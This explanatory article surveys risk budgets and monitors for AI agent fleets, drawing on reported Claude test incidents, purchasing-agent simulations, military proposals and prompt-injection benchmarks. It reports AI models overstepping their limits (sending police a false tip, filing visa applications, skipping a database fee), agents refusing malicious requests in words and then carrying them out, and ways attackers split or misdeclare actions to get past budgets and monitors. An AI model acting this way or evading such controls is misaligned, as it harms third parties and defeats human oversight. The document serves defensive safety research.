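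Anthropic had told its Claude model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A program that approved actions by checking them against this list could have allowed the false tip. A risk budget based on the same list could have deducted nothing for it.

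Repetition wouldn't necessarily have used up such a budget either. Anthropic's tests also resulted in 20 visa applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If each application counts as zero against the budget, the total for all 20 is still zero. In another case, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee, so a spending limit would have recorded no cost.

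A person who read the false tip before the model sent it might well have objected, which favours human approval. But the test was automated, and the developer experiment suggests that someone who had already clicked through 50 prompts could easily have missed the tip.

One remedy is to deduct points for unfamiliar actions by default. An agent with 100 points a day might lose 20 for each form it submits to an outside website, unless someone has classified the form as harmless. It could then submit at most five unclassified forms a day. This would have limited the visa applications, though not prevented the first false tip. It would also obstruct agents whose ordinary work involves filling in forms. The software still has to recognise that an action submits something, which is harder when an agent uses a harmless-looking service, such as a link shortener, for another purpose.

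Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not report how many incidents occurred or what share of test runs they affected, so outsiders cannot estimate a sensible risk charge from the report. Anthropic found that the new tools blocked every case it described, but this is weaker evidence than Apollo's test with unseen attacks because Anthropic already knew about these cases.

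Most of the cases were found in a review of old transcripts that began in July. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". If an operator takes two months to discover that a charge is too low, a daily budget will reset about 60 times before anyone corrects the charge.

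## A shared budget for a fleet of AI agents

A permission prompt or a classifier judges one action by one AI agent. An organisation that runs many agents also has to worry about what they do together. Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, illustrate this with a company that has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company is willing to put $250,000 at risk in a trading day. If a supplier's price alert gives all 50 a good reason to buy at once, and each places one $50,000 order, the company spends $2.5 million without any agent breaking its limit. Even if the company could recover three quarters of the money, it would lose $625,000.

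Their remedy, the irreversibility budget, is a risk budget that the whole fleet shares. For each action, the runtime estimates the loss that would probably remain after refunds and cancellations, counts it against the budget, and refuses the action if it would take the total over the cap. *Atomix* (2026), an earlier system from the same group, delays an action's outside effects until it is safe to release them, but it handles them one at a time and keeps no running total.

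### What an action costs

The charge is the 95th percentile of the loss left after recovery, which is the value-at-risk of that single action. In the researchers' simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase on average, and less than 48% only about one time in 20. So

charge = 0.52 × value of the purchase

At this rate, a budget of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of purchases. The company loses an average of 25 cents per dollar of purchases, so if it uses the whole budget, it will lose about $120,000 on average. The other $130,000 is a margin for losses above that average.

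Charging the budget for unrecoverable loss distinguishes between actions that would count equally against a spending cap. A $40,000 order that the supplier will cancel for free might use almost none of the budget, while a signed contract for the same amount could use $40,000 of it.

The 95th percentile works for purchases because nearly every purchase in the simulation loses something. But the value-at-risk of a rare disaster is zero, so agents could take any number of such risks without using any of the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that value-at-risk may be the wrong measure and say their design would work with another. They also suggest separate budgets for harms that have no common unit, such as lost money and leaked data.

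### Keeping the model away from the price

The runtime looks up each type of action in a registry to determine how much of the risk budget it uses. It doesn't rely on the model's description, because an attacker who has manipulated the model could have it describe a final payment as refundable. The runtime identifies the type from evidence such as which tool made the request, the tool's signed specification, and the address and format of the request. A receipt later confirms what happened. If several types could match, the runtime deducts the largest amount listed for any of them. Submitting an unfamiliar web form, like the one Claude Haiku 4.5 used to send police a false tip, would then probably use a lot of the budget instead of none.

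The charge starts as a cautious estimate based on the tool's specification. Staff then adjust it by replaying old records and comparing the charges with actual losses. The organisation therefore has to trust whoever writes the specifications and runs the pricing service. If the purchasing department did both, it could loosen its own limit by lowering the charges, much as JPMorgan's new model did for its traders.

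### Reserve, confirm, cancel

The runtime keeps a ledger for each agent, one for each workflow (a group of agents working on the same job) and one for the tenant, meaning the organisation that owns them. Each action goes through up to three steps:

1. **Reserve.** Before the agent acts, the runtime calculates the charge and checks all three ledgers. If the charge would take any of them over its budget, the runtime refuses the action. Otherwise it reserves the amount in all three.
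2. **Confirm.** Once the action has gone through, the runtime records the reserved amount as spent.
3. **Cancel.** If the action doesn't go ahead, or the organisation successfully reverses it, the runtime returns the amount to the ledgers.

For example, a $50,000 order has a charge of $26,000. If the agent has $30,000 left, its workflow $60,000 and the company $20,000, the runtime refuses the order because the charge exceeds the balance in the company's ledger.

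The runtime has to check the balance and reserve the amount as a single operation. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for authorising payments, gives an example in which two $4,000 requests arrive together when only $5,000 remains. If the software checked both requests before deducting either, it would approve both. The protocol's ledger processes them one after the other, so it approves one and refuses the other.

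The runtime also has to count a confirmation only once, even if the message arrives twice. Agents can repeat the action itself, too. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) examined 10,152 agent runs and found that agents often repeat a request when they can't tell whether the first one worked. The repeated request can carry a new identifier, so the software can't rely on identifiers to recognise it.

The accounting takes little time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured a median of 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge across three ledgers on one computer. A real system would be slower, because it would have to save every change to disk and coordinate between computers.

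### The simulated price spike

The main simulation follows the 50 purchasing agents through 1,000 time steps. Normally, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step. For 50 steps, a price spike raises this to 5%. The agents propose about 24 routine purchases and 125 during the spike, with a median value of about $15,000. The researchers ran each setting 300 times.

When each purchase was only checked separately, the company's losses exceeded its $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, losses averaged 0.48 times the tolerance, as expected for a budget that is almost fully used, and did not exceed the tolerance in any of the 300 runs. This result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.3%.

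The gap widened as the fleet grew:

| Number of agents | Average loss with separate checks | Average loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |

The figure of 48 follows mostly from the set-up. A thousand agents buy 20 times as much as 50 do, while the company's tolerance stays at $250,000. If the company had raised its tolerance to $5 million as the fleet grew, the losses would still have been about 2.4 times the tolerance. The separate checks did not limit the total, so they were bound to fail once demand was high enough.

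A circuit breaker, another way to limit the fleet's total losses, stops the fleet when observed losses reach the tolerance. When it detected losses instantly, they reached 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 steps, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, because the agents had already made the purchases by the time it stopped them.

The simulation also included attackers who tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into payments below the $50,000 limit. Separate checks let all of it through, and total losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 no matter how finely the attackers split the money, because ten payments of $5,000 use as much of the budget as one of $50,000.

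A simple cap on total spending would also have stopped the splitting, but the budget permits more work for the same level of safety. When some purchases were refundable and others final, the budget allowed 1.8 times as much purchasing as a cap on face value, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that charged every type of purchase at the same rate. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

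### What the limit blocks

With a $250,000 budget, the agents could make all their routine purchases before the spike but only 14% of those they proposed during it. Some of the blocked purchases may have been good ones, since the price alert gave the agents a real reason to buy. The runtime's basic rule is first come, first served, so the purchases it accepts aren't necessarily the most valuable. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest giving low-value requests less priority as the budget runs down, but this requires a reliable estimate of each request's value.

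The spike used up the budget, and routine work stopped until the budget reset at the start of the next window. A larger budget leaves more room for such spikes but is less safe. With the budget doubled to $500,000, losses exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in 33% of runs.

Dividing the budget helps protect ordinary work. In one test, a rogue workflow used so much of the shared budget that an ordinary one could complete only 48% of its work. Limiting workflows to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. In the splitting attack, the attackers moved $200,000 instead of $459,000 when each agent was limited to 5% of the budget.

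Another option is re-authorisation, in which someone with authority approves extra actions after the budget runs out. The runtime records these actions in a separate account, so approving them doesn't enlarge the ordinary budget. In the simulation, allowing 50 approvals per window restored 93% of the work after the spike and added $75,000 of exposure.

The researchers don't count approved losses as overdraws, because someone chose to accept them. That is fair if the approver considers each request. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so an approver facing 50 requests might allow nearly all of them. Limiting the number of approvals is also a weak limit on risk, because fifty approved orders of $50,000 each would add $1.3 million in charges, more than five times the ordinary budget. Giving the approver a risk budget too would be safer.

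A patient attacker can exploit the resets. When attackers spread their transfers over three windows, 72% of the campaign got through. To defend against this, a second, longer-term cap of 1.5 times the tolerance for all three windows was tested, but it either stopped ordinary work or made no difference.

Routine purchases use about 85% of the budget in each window, or about 2.55 budgets over three windows. A long-term cap below 2.55 budgets therefore blocks ordinary work, while a cap of 3 is no stricter than the existing budget that resets each window. A useful cap has to be between 2.55 and 3 budgets, but even that would not stop an attacker who used the allowance before the routine purchases did.

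### When the charges are wrong

The runtime limits the total of the charges, so it limits actual losses only if the charges are about right. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested what happens when they are not:

| Condition | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| Attackers' final payments misdeclared as refundable | 77% |
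| Spike lowers average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Same, but the runtime raises charges after 5 steps | 39% |

If charges are halved to 26 cents per dollar, the budget covers about $962,000 of purchases. The average loss on these is about $240,000, so a loss only slightly above average exceeds $250,000. The chance of this is close to the 33% for a doubled budget.

Charges that are too high do less harm than charges that are too low, and are easier to notice. When the researchers quadrupled the charges, the agents could make only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. The researchers therefore recommend erring on the high side. But staff would probably complain only about charges that were too high, as JPMorgan's traders did, so charges could gradually fall.

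In this test, attackers misdeclared final payments as refundable and moved $1.0 million, compared with $459,000 when the types were declared correctly. The registry is meant to prevent this, but if a tool's specification is wrong, the runtime will apply the wrong charge every time.

**Lower recovery.** The event that makes all the agents buy can also make their purchases harder to reverse. For example, a supplier facing hundreds of cancellations might stop giving refunds. If the agents buy $200,000 of goods before the spike and $281,000 during it, their charges add up to $250,000, which is exactly the budget. But the expected loss is 0.25 × $200,000 + 0.75 × $281,000, or about $261,000.

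The runtime can raise its charges when it detects such an event, but it has very little time. A delay of five steps still led to overdraws in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than having no detector. This is because the agents propose about 2.5 purchases per step during the spike, which use roughly $20,000 of the budget. At that rate, an untouched budget would last about 13 steps and a half-spent one about six.

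The company could instead always charge purchases as if recovery would be low. If it expected to lose 75 cents per dollar, it would have to charge at least that much, and the budget would cover no more than $333,000 of purchases. Routine work alone requires about $409,000, so the company would have to block nearly a fifth of its ordinary purchases or accept a larger possible loss.

### Do AI agents make the same mistakes?

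How much this matters depends on how often agents fail together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. τ-bench tests agents that use tools to help a user, and AgentDojo tests whether malicious instructions can hijack such agents.

Across 165 τ-bench tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, agents given the same task chose the same kinds of outside action, such as a refund or a deletion, far more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because two competent clerks asked to refund the same customer would also take the same action.

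The AgentDojo results are more relevant. They cover 35 malicious instructions, each of which at least 20 agents met while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that met a given instruction took the same outside action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. A single malicious document could therefore affect much of a fleet.

The researchers conclude that shared triggers with correlated effects are "the common case", but the data don't support a claim that strong. The benchmark's designers planted the malicious instructions, so the runs don't measure how often real agents encounter them. Neither benchmark measured financial losses or whether recovery became harder.

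Other research suggests that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

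Better models may make the problem worse. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly they traded after accounting for the gap between an asset's price and its true value. More capable models behaved more similarly. In a simulated market, adding AI traders brought prices closer to true values, so their agreement helped when they had accurate information. But when they all read commentary falsely claiming the asset was overvalued, pricing errors in a market of only AI traders reached five to seven times the baseline.

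For a fleet's budget, the important point is that shared failures don't average out. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for a simple model of agents that share a language model. Suppose a fault in the shared model has probability p and costs each agent M on average, and let μ be each agent's average loss from independent causes. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

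M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where τ is the confidence level, such as 95%, and p is no greater than 1 − τ. If M is $10,000, p is 1% and μ is zero, the expected loss is $100 per agent, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $2,000 per agent. For 50 agents, that is $100,000 instead of $5,000. If the agents' failures were independent, the worst-case average would fall towards $100 per agent as the fleet grew.

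Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, recommend limiting how many agents depend on one model. But buying models from several companies may not be enough. Ross and colleagues found that models from the same provider were not significantly more similar than models from different providers, though they compared only 21 pairs.

### Sahoo's budget for military agents

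*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already proposed an irreversibility budget for military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible). Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an order to release a weapon scores 1. When the agent's total score reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person re-authorises it. The agent must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so that the commander can intervene earlier.

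Sahoo adds a shared limit for groups of agents. In a hypothetical mission, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5.0 each but a joint budget of 25.0, so they can't all use their full allowance. The shared limit serves the same purpose as the company's ledger in the purchasing example. Sahoo reports no experiment.

Sahoo wants the scores to reflect how many people or things an action affects, but they can't exceed 1, so an attack that destroys a city counts the same as one that destroys a truck if both score 1. The budget alone would also let a drone transmit five weapon-release orders before it had to pause. Actions like these need individual approval regardless of the budget.

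Another weakness is that Sahoo's system counts an action after the agent has carried it out. A drone that has used 4.9 of its 5.0 could take an action that scores 1 and finish at 5.9. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's runtime would refuse that action.

Sahoo's budget also conflicts with another part of the same proposal, an overall measure of human control. This is the lowest of six scores, including the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. If the overall measure falls below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. A drone with a budget of 5.0 would therefore face this restriction after using just over 2.0, long before the official limit.

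Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that adding up scores suits a few closely supervised agents, but not a large fleet with correlated losses and attackers who split or misdeclare their actions. The criticism partly applies to their own system, which also adds up separate charges and overdrew its budget in 59% of runs when recovery fell. Its clearer advantages are that it checks the budget before an agent acts and measures charges in money.

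Both proposals mention the risk of attacks on the budget itself. Sahoo warns that false data could push military agents into a restricted mode without a direct attack on them. In a company, attackers could reserve so much of the budget that honest agents have none left.

### Refunds, delegation and real models

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, but other researchers have worked on some of what the two left untested. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did not deploy their system with real agents. They set the charges using the same probabilities that generated the losses, which probably made the budget look safer than it would be, since a real operator would have to learn the charges from experience or get them from an insurer. They also didn't test refunds, which probably made the budget look more restrictive than it would be. Nor did they test the full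 cycle of reserving and cancelling, or delegation, in which one agent passes part of its budget to another.

Refunding a worker's budget can lead to overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget of two payments, split equally between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply gets lost. After a while the software treats A as failed and returns A's unit to the budget, and B spends it. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments in total.

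Their solution is to keep the amount reserved until the payment system proves whether the payment happened. If nobody can find out, the amount stays unavailable. This conflicts with Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's suggestion that the runtime cancel old reservations when the budget is running low. The runtime could safely cancel reservations only for actions it had never sent.

When one agent delegates to another, Zhu and Wang move part of the first agent's budget to the second, so the first can no longer spend it. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their computing budgets, enforces the same rule within a single program. Its code treats a budget as an object that can't be copied, so a parent agent can't accidentally keep budget it has given to a child agent.

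If a network failure cuts off contact between two computers, neither can safely draw on a shared budget, because the other might be using the same part of it. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can keep working in this situation only if each computer already has its own share. Separate shares are less flexible than a common pool. The proof concerns accounting and does not help an operator choose the charges.

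Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, provides evidence from real models, though with a limit on commands instead of risk. Three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) worked on a task with a joint limit of 20 commands. Each version of the experiment had only five runs:

| Version | Runs that exceeded 20 commands |
|---|---|
| Agents knew the limit, but nothing enforced it | 5 of 5 |
| Agents also saw a live count | 4 of 5 |
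| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Executor had a quota of 14 and verifier a quota of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Without enforcement, the teams used 57 to 72 commands. The live count reduced the median from 70 to 29 but didn't keep most teams within the limit. Refusing further commands kept them within it, and they made about as much progress on the task as before.

The fixed quotas worked at least as well as the shared limit. This may be because the agents' roles were known in advance, so Heng could estimate how many commands each would need. The purchasing agents' needs are harder to predict, which makes a shared budget more useful for them.

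An earlier trial by Heng shows how a limit can fail even when software enforces it. The software counted entries in an internal record rather than the shell commands teams issued, and teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. Across 27 runs, the enforcement made no difference to how many teams passed.

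## Budgets within a single AI agent's task

A single agent can exceed its risk budget over the course of a task even if each step is within the limit, just as a fleet can when each agent stays within its own limit. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), a user asks an AI agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a working file and sends the contents through an external email service. Each of these four steps might pass a check on its own, but together they leak the customers' data.

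Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. They tracked the most sensitive data it had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. From most of the runs, they estimated how often each level of risk led to a violation within a few steps. They then tested this monitor on the other 72 runs:

| Check | Violations caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
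|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Same model, also shown the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Monitor that tracks the whole run | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The comparison favours the monitor because its risk levels were calculated using rules similar to those that defined a violation. The rules are based on which tool an agent used, not on what it wrote, so an email with every personal detail removed could still count as a leak.

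Violations also depended heavily on the type of task, occurring in all the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs but only 3–4% of the others. Flagging every communication and data-handling run before its first step would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some types of task are much riskier than others, but weak evidence that tracking risk at each step helps.

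### A budget for the worst outcomes

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give each task a risk budget. Part of the charge for each step comes from a formula:

charge = base × operation × destination × personal data + name penalty

The base score ranges from 0.5 for a low-risk tool to 12 for a critical one, depending mainly on keywords such as "read" or "transfer". The system multiplies it by an operation factor of 0.8 for reading, 1.8 for sending something over a network or 2.2 for an irreversible action, and by another 1.8 if the destination is external. Reading an ordinary file therefore scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while emailing an external address scores at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9. A language model also scores the step, and the system combines the two scores and rescales the result to suit the budget, which was 20 in the main experiments.

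The charge for a step also depends on its output, which nobody knows in advance. Before each step, the system therefore samples 200 possible outputs, calculates a charge for each, and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. This is close to the expected shortfall of the step. The system compares it with the remaining budget:

- **Below the remaining budget:** the step goes ahead.
- **Equal to it:** the step goes ahead, and then the task stops.
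- **Above it:** the system refuses the step, returns to the state before it, and has the agent try a different action. After a few failed attempts (three, for example), it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the task.

Suppose an agent has 8 of its 20 points left and tries to upload a report. The upload would usually use 1 point, but its worst outcomes average 9, so the system blocks it. The agent then proposes uploading a version without customer names, whose worst outcomes average 3. The system allows this upload, which uses 1 point and leaves 7.

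The middle rule will rarely apply, since the estimate must equal the remaining budget exactly. A more important limitation is that the system checks only the next step and deducts the actual charge, not the worst-case estimate. If ten steps each have an independent 2% chance of exceeding the remaining budget, the chance of at least one overdraw is about 18%.

### Fewer successful attacks, but still many

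Pan and colleagues compared their system with eleven other defences on three benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against several kinds of attack, these shares of attacks succeeded, averaged over four language models:

| Type of attack | No defence | Best other defence | Risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in tool results | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
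| Hidden backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

When there was no attack, agents with the budget completed 63.6% of their tasks, compared with 61.8% for agents with no defence. The results were stronger on AgentDojo, where the budget cut the attack success rate for GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4% and task completion barely changed (76.9% to 76.4%). GuardAgent, which checks each action separately, also cut the rate to 1.4%, but agents using it completed only 50% of their tasks. On the third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the budget raised GPT-5.2's safety score from 0.63 to 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the best other defence.

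These improvements are substantial, but nearly half of the attacks through the prompt still succeeded. Pan and colleagues also chose the budget of 20 by comparing several sizes against the same kind of attack, so it might work less well elsewhere.

In an experiment that removed parts of the system one at a time, 85.5% of attacks through the prompt succeeded without the budget limit, and 78.9% succeeded when an ordinary average replaced the worst outcomes in the risk estimate. The second result supports looking at the worst outcomes. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a running total, because no version combined the worst-outcome estimate with a fixed limit on each step.

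The system gives more weight to the worst of the sampled outcomes, and removing these weights raised the success rate of attacks from 45.2% to 62.5%. This is puzzling because, with the reported settings, the largest weight is only 5% greater than the smallest, so removing them should have made almost no difference.

It is also unclear how often the budget blocks legitimate work. Pan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 36.7% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but this is the share of tasks the agent failed to complete for any reason. An agent with no defence to block anything has a rate of 43.3% on the same measure.

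The system needs 2.3 times as much computing as an undefended agent, mostly for the sampling. Random errors in the risk scores weaken its defense only slightly. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the scores, the success rate of attacks rose by half a percentage point, though task completion fell by four points. They didn't test systematic errors, such as low risk scores for dangerous tools with harmless names.

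### Charging for actions instead of exploration

A task can also grow as it proceeds. An agent asked to repair a website might create child agents to find the fault and draft solutions, and these might create more. Deducting from the risk budget for every child agent would discourage useful exploration, but letting every child agent change the live site would be dangerous.

Wang proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, in which child agents explore in a sandbox without using any of the risk budget. The charge comes only when one of them wants to do something irreversible, or wants access that would make this possible. A program called the governor then handles the request:

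1. It applies fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden destinations.
2. It calculates an upper limit on the probability that the action causes a catastrophe.
3. If this exceeds the remaining budget, it refuses or asks for a narrower request.
4. Otherwise, it deducts the charge and authorises the action once.

A retry needs a new charge, because the first attempt may already have done harm. If a person approves a request, the governor still checks it and deducts the charge.

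Wang uses the union bound to guarantee that the chance of any catastrophe during the task stays within the budget. If the budget is 5% and each irreversible action is charged 1%, the agents can take five such actions in total. The guarantee holds no matter how many agents the task creates.

It assumes that the sandbox prevents the harm, that the definition of a catastrophe covers the harms that matter, and that nobody tampers with the governor. The hardest condition to meet is that each charge must be at least the action's true chance of causing a catastrophe, even after an agent has picked out the difficult cases. Wang notes that a trained monitor's score doesn't meet this condition by itself.

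Wang tested the idea only in simulations. In one, an agent with a risk budget of 5% generated several candidate solutions and used the one that looked best. Deducting 1% for every candidate limited the agent to five. When the system deducted 1% only for the candidate used, the best number to generate was 14, and the average value of the result was 5.8% higher. Part of this gain comes from the assumption that a system that deducts for every candidate never restores the 1% for those the agent discards.

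The other simulation shows what can happen without a cap on the total. Suppose each agent with permission to act has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gives the same permission to R others on average:

| R | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

In the last case, reducing the risk per agent to 0.001% only lowers the overall chance to 51.1%, because the number of agents may keep growing forever. Making each agent safer is then almost useless unless something also limits how many agents can act.

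A budget also doesn't determine how long permission lasts. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats Wang's charge as one possible part of a larger system, which would need to revoke old permissions when agents are replaced or restored from an earlier version.

### How an average can hide the dangerous part

Conformal risk control is a way to set a safety threshold without an exact probability for each action. It starts with any risk score, even one on an arbitrary scale, and a set of past runs whose outcomes are known. For each possible threshold, the operator counts the harmful runs it would have let through. With n past runs and a target of α, the operator picks the most permissive threshold for which

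(harmful runs let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 past runs and a target of 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones, since (9 + 1) / 100 = 10%. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next run is harmful.

The chance of harm in the next run is then at most 10% on average, provided that new runs are like the old ones (formally, that the runs are exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect the probabilities). A new kind of attack can break this condition. A small sample also limits how strict the target can be. With 99 runs, the target can't be below 1%.

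The guarantee covers only the quantity that the operator chose to limit. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting the share of harmful steps can fail badly. One leak in 50 steps is a rate of only 2%, so a long run can meet a 5% limit and still leak everything.

Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, using 984 recorded runs from each of two small models. The threshold kept the rate per step within its limit. But at three of the four settings they highlight, as many runs ended in harm as with no protection (13.3% in two cases and 22.5% in the third). When they instead limited the share of runs with any harm, the average stayed within the target, but the strictest targets stopped almost every run.

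A running total avoids this problem because harmless steps never reduce the total. But it can still hide which part of an action is dangerous. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the separate fields of an action. A payment might have an amount, an account number and a message. Text from an untrusted email may reasonably influence the message, but it should never set the account number.

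In a test on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the information that agents read, Rahman and colleagues set an overall limit of 10% on attacker-changed fields that the system let through. The actual rate was 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked target field. Target fields determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or account number.

If one kind of field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall failure limit of α allows up to α/p of that kind to fail. Target fields were about 12% of the fields in the main tests, so an overall limit of 1% allows about 8% of target fields to fail.

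The strongest technical objection to a single total is that it treats many small risks the same as one large one. At 0.4 points per read, a budget of 20 points allows either 50 harmless reads or one dangerous transfer that is charged 20 points. If the charges are accurate and all harms share a common unit, an organisation may not mind which it gets. But an organisation that wants almost no risk to its passwords can't set that limit with a single total unless it makes the whole budget tiny.

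### Separate limits and their cost

The remedy that Rahman and colleagues propose is a separate threshold and limit for each kind of field. They compared it with a single limit by replaying attacks on six models:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if the system refuses suspicious actions | Tasks completed if it restores suspicious fields | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
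| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Separate limits | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate limits stopped all the attacks, but agents completed far fewer tasks. Restoring a field to a value the system trusts, such as the account number the user gave, reversed much of that drop. The completion rates were estimated from recorded runs, so they don't show whether a live agent would have found another way to finish.

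Separate thresholds also worked better in new conditions. Rahman and colleagues set thresholds on one group of attacks and models, then applied them unchanged to eight other combinations. Separate thresholds kept failures in target fields below 2% in every case, while a single threshold did so in only 57.5%. Ordinary fixed thresholds for each kind of field did as well as conformal ones in this test, so most of the benefit came from separating the fields.

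Rare fields can be the most dangerous, but the method has trouble setting separate limits for them. The samples used to set the thresholds contained at most 22 passwords or other credentials per model, and sometimes none, which is too few to support a separate 1% limit. The researchers therefore grouped credentials with target fields and commands. They observed no failures in credentials, but the 1% guarantee covers only the group's average, which can hide a higher failure rate in credentials, just as an overall limit can.

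A task budget could keep separate totals for payments, private data and deletions, like the separate accounts for money and human life in Zhang, Brodsky and Jajodia's model. Each total would need its own limit, and an agent could reach one limit while still well below the others.

### Can an agent judge its own risk?

All these methods need an estimate of each step's risk, and a budget can't make up for a poor estimate. Yu and colleagues prove this for the case where the system can't tell harmful tasks from harmless ones. If a share p of tasks is harmful and the operator wants harm in at most α of all tasks, the system must block at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones. With p = 20% and α = 5%, it must block at least 75% of them.

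The agent itself is an obvious source of estimates, since it knows what it is trying to do. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models on 328 simulated situations, such as deleting files to free up disk space. They tested each situation in three ways:

| Test | Range of pass rates |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk in a short description | 98.5–99.7% |
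| Recognise it in a full record of an agent's actions | 60–88% |
| Continue the task without taking a risky action | 5–26% |

GPT-4o, for example, recognised 81% of the risks in the full records but acted safely only 9% of the time.

The gap is real but smaller than the test results indicate. The researchers built the tests from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so safe behaviour was bound to look rare. Every situation in the first two tests was dangerous, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are also now old.

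*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models refused a malicious request in words but later began to carry it out, often starting with harmless-looking steps such as inspecting files. The software didn't end the task after a refusal, so the agent kept planning.

A separate check can make better use of a model's knowledge. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, using a short summary of the situation. GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour rose to 72%, compared with 54% with only safety instructions added to the agent's prompt. It therefore seems better for a separate reviewer, not the acting agent, to set how much of the budget an action uses. But the reviewer only has to identify risky actions, whereas a budget also requires an estimate of how risky each one is.

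### DreamGuard: predicting accumulated risk

Another option is a small model trained to predict risk. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that keeps a compact memory of the task so far. Before each action, the model estimates the chance of immediate harm and the risk that has built up over earlier steps. The system then allows, holds or blocks the action. This takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for some checks that use a large language model.

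Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on part of Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, and tested it on the rest and on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

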